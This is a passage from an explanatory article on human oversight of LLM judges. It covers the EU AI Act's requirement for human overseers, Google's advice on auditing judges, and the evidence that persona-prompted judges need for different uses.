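For some systems, the law already requires the overseer to be human. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

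The Act requires these overseers to be "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. Under Article 26, organizations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two personas wouldn't satisfy this rule, even if their judgments closely matched those of human raters.

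These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't cover every persona-prompted judge, because much chatbot testing and comment moderation falls outside the high-risk category. It also doesn't stop a human overseer from using a judge as a tool. But a judge that marks students' exams can be a high-risk system, in which case it needs its own human overseer.

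### Four uses and the evidence they need

Some checks make sense for any judge. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges. Google recommends scoring the same output several times to see whether the verdict changes, and measuring agreement with human experts, corrected for chance. It also recommends using a separate prompt for each criterion and comparing at least two models.

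Google suggests that developers can detect a decline in evaluation quality by comparing models, without immediate human review. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but their agreement is weak evidence that an output is safe. For a persona-prompted judge, the comparison should also include the same judge without the persona. What other evidence developers need depends on what the judge is for.

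**Drafting test cases** with personas requires the least evidence, because people can discard bad cases. A developer might ask a model to write questions as a teenager, nurse or fraudster to expose a chatbot's faults. The personas are worth using if these questions uncover more faults, confirmed by people, than the same number of questions written without personas. The personas don't have to resemble actual teenagers or nurses, but the developer shouldn't claim that those groups have tested the chatbot.

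How well **screening before human review** works depends on how many harmful replies the judge passes. Suppose it sends 500 of 10,000 replies to human reviewers and passes the other 9,500. Reading the 500 shows how many were false alarms, but reviewers also need to read a random sample of the 9,500 to estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed. If they read 300 and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed replies are harmful. As many as 95 harmful replies could still have passed, which may be acceptable for mild rudeness but not for instructions for making a weapon. A developer who cares about particular groups also needs members of those groups to review some of the passed replies.

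Estimating a group's opinion requires a suitable sample of ratings from the group itself, both to correct the judge and to measure the remaining uncertainty. In a study by Mehrotra and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness using personas. Confidence intervals calculated from its ratings alone contained the true average for an age group only 13.3% of the time, compared with 95% after correction with human ratings.

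**Making the final decision** requires evidence about individual verdicts, because a correct average doesn't help someone whose comment the judge wrongly removed. For low-stakes work, such as choosing which of two prompt drafts to develop further, passing the alternative annotator test on similar material may be enough. For decisions that seriously affect people, the developer also needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and which people those mistakes affect. Someone with the authority to reverse the verdict has to be available to hear appeals, with enough time and information to disagree with the judge.
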